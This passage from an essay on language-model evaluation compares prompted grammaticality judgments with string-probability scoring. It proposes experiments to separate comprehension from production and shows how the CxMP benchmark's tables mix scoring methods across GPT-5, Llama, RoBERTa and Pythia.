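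Song and colleagues prefer to treat prompted answers as explicit knowledge, separate from the implicit generalisations a model uses to produce text. A model may have learned such knowledge from grammar books, corrected essays and arguments about usage, and be able to apply it. Pasternak describes an extreme form of this view, in which such knowledge is factual, like knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening. If so, the accuracy of prompted answers would reveal little about a model's command of language.

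The absence of an own-model advantage is evidence against privileged access to string probabilities, but it is not, by itself, evidence for two separate stores of knowledge. It is also consistent with a single body of knowledge that prompted answers and string probabilities both measure noisily. Near-twins with the same training would share that knowledge, so model A's answers would predict its twin's probabilities about as well as A's own.

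Pasternak suggests a third possibility, that prompting measures something like comprehension and string probability measures something like production. A language model has to both interpret input and generate output, and it may not use the same knowledge for both. The two sentences are input in a forced choice, but they are treated as output when a researcher computes their probabilities. On this view, neither method is the true measure of a model's linguistic ability, and the two should complement each other.

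This view fits Pasternak's results with invented stress markers. But the two methods differ in more than input and output, because a prompt also requires an explicit judgment, as Pasternak notes. The experiment therefore can't show which difference mattered.

### Evidence that would separate them

One useful experiment would test how a model interprets a sentence without asking it whether the sentence is good. A researcher could compute the probability of the continuation "Her friend did not get one" after "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" and after "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK". Someone who understands the stress should expect that continuation more after the sentence with "TEACHER". Pasternak suggests a related approach, using tasks such as writing code, which models have practised far more than judging sentences.

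Another experiment would be to fine-tune an open model on text that uses a new construction many times but never discusses it, then test both measures on fresh examples. A researcher could also suppress an internal signal, such as the one Wang and colleagues' classifier detects, and see which measure gets worse. The table gives the result that each reading most naturally predicts.

| Experiment | One body of knowledge | Separate explicit knowledge | Comprehension beside production |
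|---|---|---|---|
| Test comprehension without asking for a judgment | Results resemble both measures | Results resemble string probability | Results resemble prompted answers |
| Train on examples of a construction, without discussion | Both measures improve | String probability improves much more | Prompted answers improve if the model learns to interpret the construction |
| Suppress a signal that string probability depends on | Both measures get worse | Prompted answers largely survive | Prompted answers survive if interpretation doesn't use the signal |

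These predictions are not certain to hold. For instance, a model might generalise from examples to an explicit rule, and suppressing an internal signal might damage many abilities at once. The experiments would be most informative if they were all run on the same models and sentences.

Researchers would also need to control for what can be predicted from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. A string's probability can also be partly predicted from its text. Before treating a correlation between answers and probabilities as evidence that the model is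 reporting those probabilities, a researcher should check how much of the correlation word frequency and length can explain.

### Tables that mix methods

Many papers compare prompted closed models with directly scored open models. In CxMP, Oba and Sugawara compared GPT-5's prompted choices with open models' mean log-probabilities, and described GPT-5 as an "approximate upper bound" for those models. They report that GPT-5 interpreted most constructions accurately, while open models with 70 billion parameters still struggled with some. Small models trained on about as much language as a child encounters stayed close to chance.

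The gap between GPT-5 and an open model such as Llama 3.1 70B has two sources. Write $G_P$ for GPT-5's prompted score, $L_D$ for Llama's score from string probabilities, and $L_P$ for the score Llama would get with GPT-5's prompt. Then

$$G_P - L_D = (G_P - L_P) + (L_P - L_D)$$

The first bracket compares two models by one method, and the second compares two methods on one model. CxMP reports $G_P$ and $L_D$ but not $L_P$, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from each difference. If GPT-5 scores 95% and Llama 75%, for example, the 20-point gap could come mostly from the models or mostly from the methods.

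| Llama's prompted score | Difference between models | Difference between methods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 75% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 65% | 30 points | −10 points |

In the first row, most of the apparent difference between the models comes from the method. In the last row, the mixed comparison understates GPT-5's lead. Both cases are plausible, because Pasternak found large differences in both directions.

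GPT-5's score isn't strictly an upper bound either, because it isn't on the same scale as the scores below it. If label bias or the wording of the prompt made GPT-5 miss some correct answers, a model scored by string probability could exceed the bound without being better. Any reasoning before the answer would make the bound too high.

The people who checked the answer key also judged two options side by side, so their results are easier to compare with GPT-5's score than with Llama's.

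Pasternak's results suggest that Hu and Levy's caution about failed prompts also applies to low scores from string probability. Oba and Sugawara found that instruction tuning lowered Llama's scores on "let alone" and on sentences like "The harder you work, the stronger you become". The tuned models may have understood these constructions less well, or their string probabilities may have become a worse measure of the same understanding, since tuning also changes what text a model tends to produce. Testing the tuned models with the prompt given to GPT-5 would help decide between these explanations.

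The comparison between production and comprehension doesn't fully apply to CxMP, because its string probabilities already partly test comprehension. A model has to use the first sentence as input to give "Gianna" a higher probability than "Nancy" at the end of the receipt item. GPT-5's prompt adds an explicit choice between two complete texts. If an open model did much better on these items with the prompt than with string probabilities, the explicit choice would be a more likely reason than a general advantage for comprehension.

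CxMP also contains a less visible mixture of methods. One of its tables compares models that predict the next word with models that fill in hidden words:

| Model | Parameters | How it learned | CxMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | Filling in hidden words | 57.3% |
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | Predicting the next word | 53.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | Filling in hidden words | 67.4% |
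| Pythia-410m | 410 million | Predicting the next word | 54.4% |

Oba and Sugawara suggest that filling in hidden words may help a model connect form and meaning. But they scored RoBERTa differently from GPT-2 and Pythia. For RoBERTa, they hid each word in turn, as Hu and Levy did with Flan-T5, so the name at the end of an item could affect the score of every earlier word. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the name could affect only its own score and that of the full stop after it. RoBERTa-large's 13-point lead over Pythia may therefore reflect the training, the scoring or both.

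Comparisons that use a single method avoid this problem. Oba and Sugawara tracked OLMo 2 through training on both CxMP and BLiMP, using the same scoring method throughout. The model reached about 80% on BLiMP after roughly 50 billion tokens and improved little afterwards, whereas its CxMP score kept rising slowly until the end of training. A change of method cannot explain this difference, although the method may suit one benchmark better than the other.

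A mixed table becomes much more useful if the researcher runs GPT-5's prompt on every open model that can follow it, with the same sentences, labels, orders and rule for reading replies. Very small models will fail the prompt for reasons unrelated to constructions, so the researcher should leave their prompted scores blank or mark them as uninformative. GPT-5's string-probability score has to stay blank.

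| Model | String probability | Same prompt, written letters |
|---|---|---|
| Small open model | Available | Often uninformative |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Available | Available, perhaps with solved examples |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | Available | Available |
| GPT-5 | Not available | Available |

Readers can then compare models within each column. The prompted column gives a fair comparison between GPT-5 and the tuned Llama, as long as GPT-5's reasoning is off or Llama is also allowed to reason. Readers can also compare methods in the rows that have two scores, to see how much the method matters for these sentences and whether its effect grows or shrinks with model size.

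We can't fill GPT-5's blank cell from open-model scores, even with a complete set. The difference between the methods might be 5 points for Llama and 15 for GPT-5, so subtracting Llama's difference from GPT-5's prompted score would give only a guess. That guess is more reasonable if several strong open models show a similar difference, but it is better to leave the cell empty if the difference varies as widely as it did among Pasternak's models.
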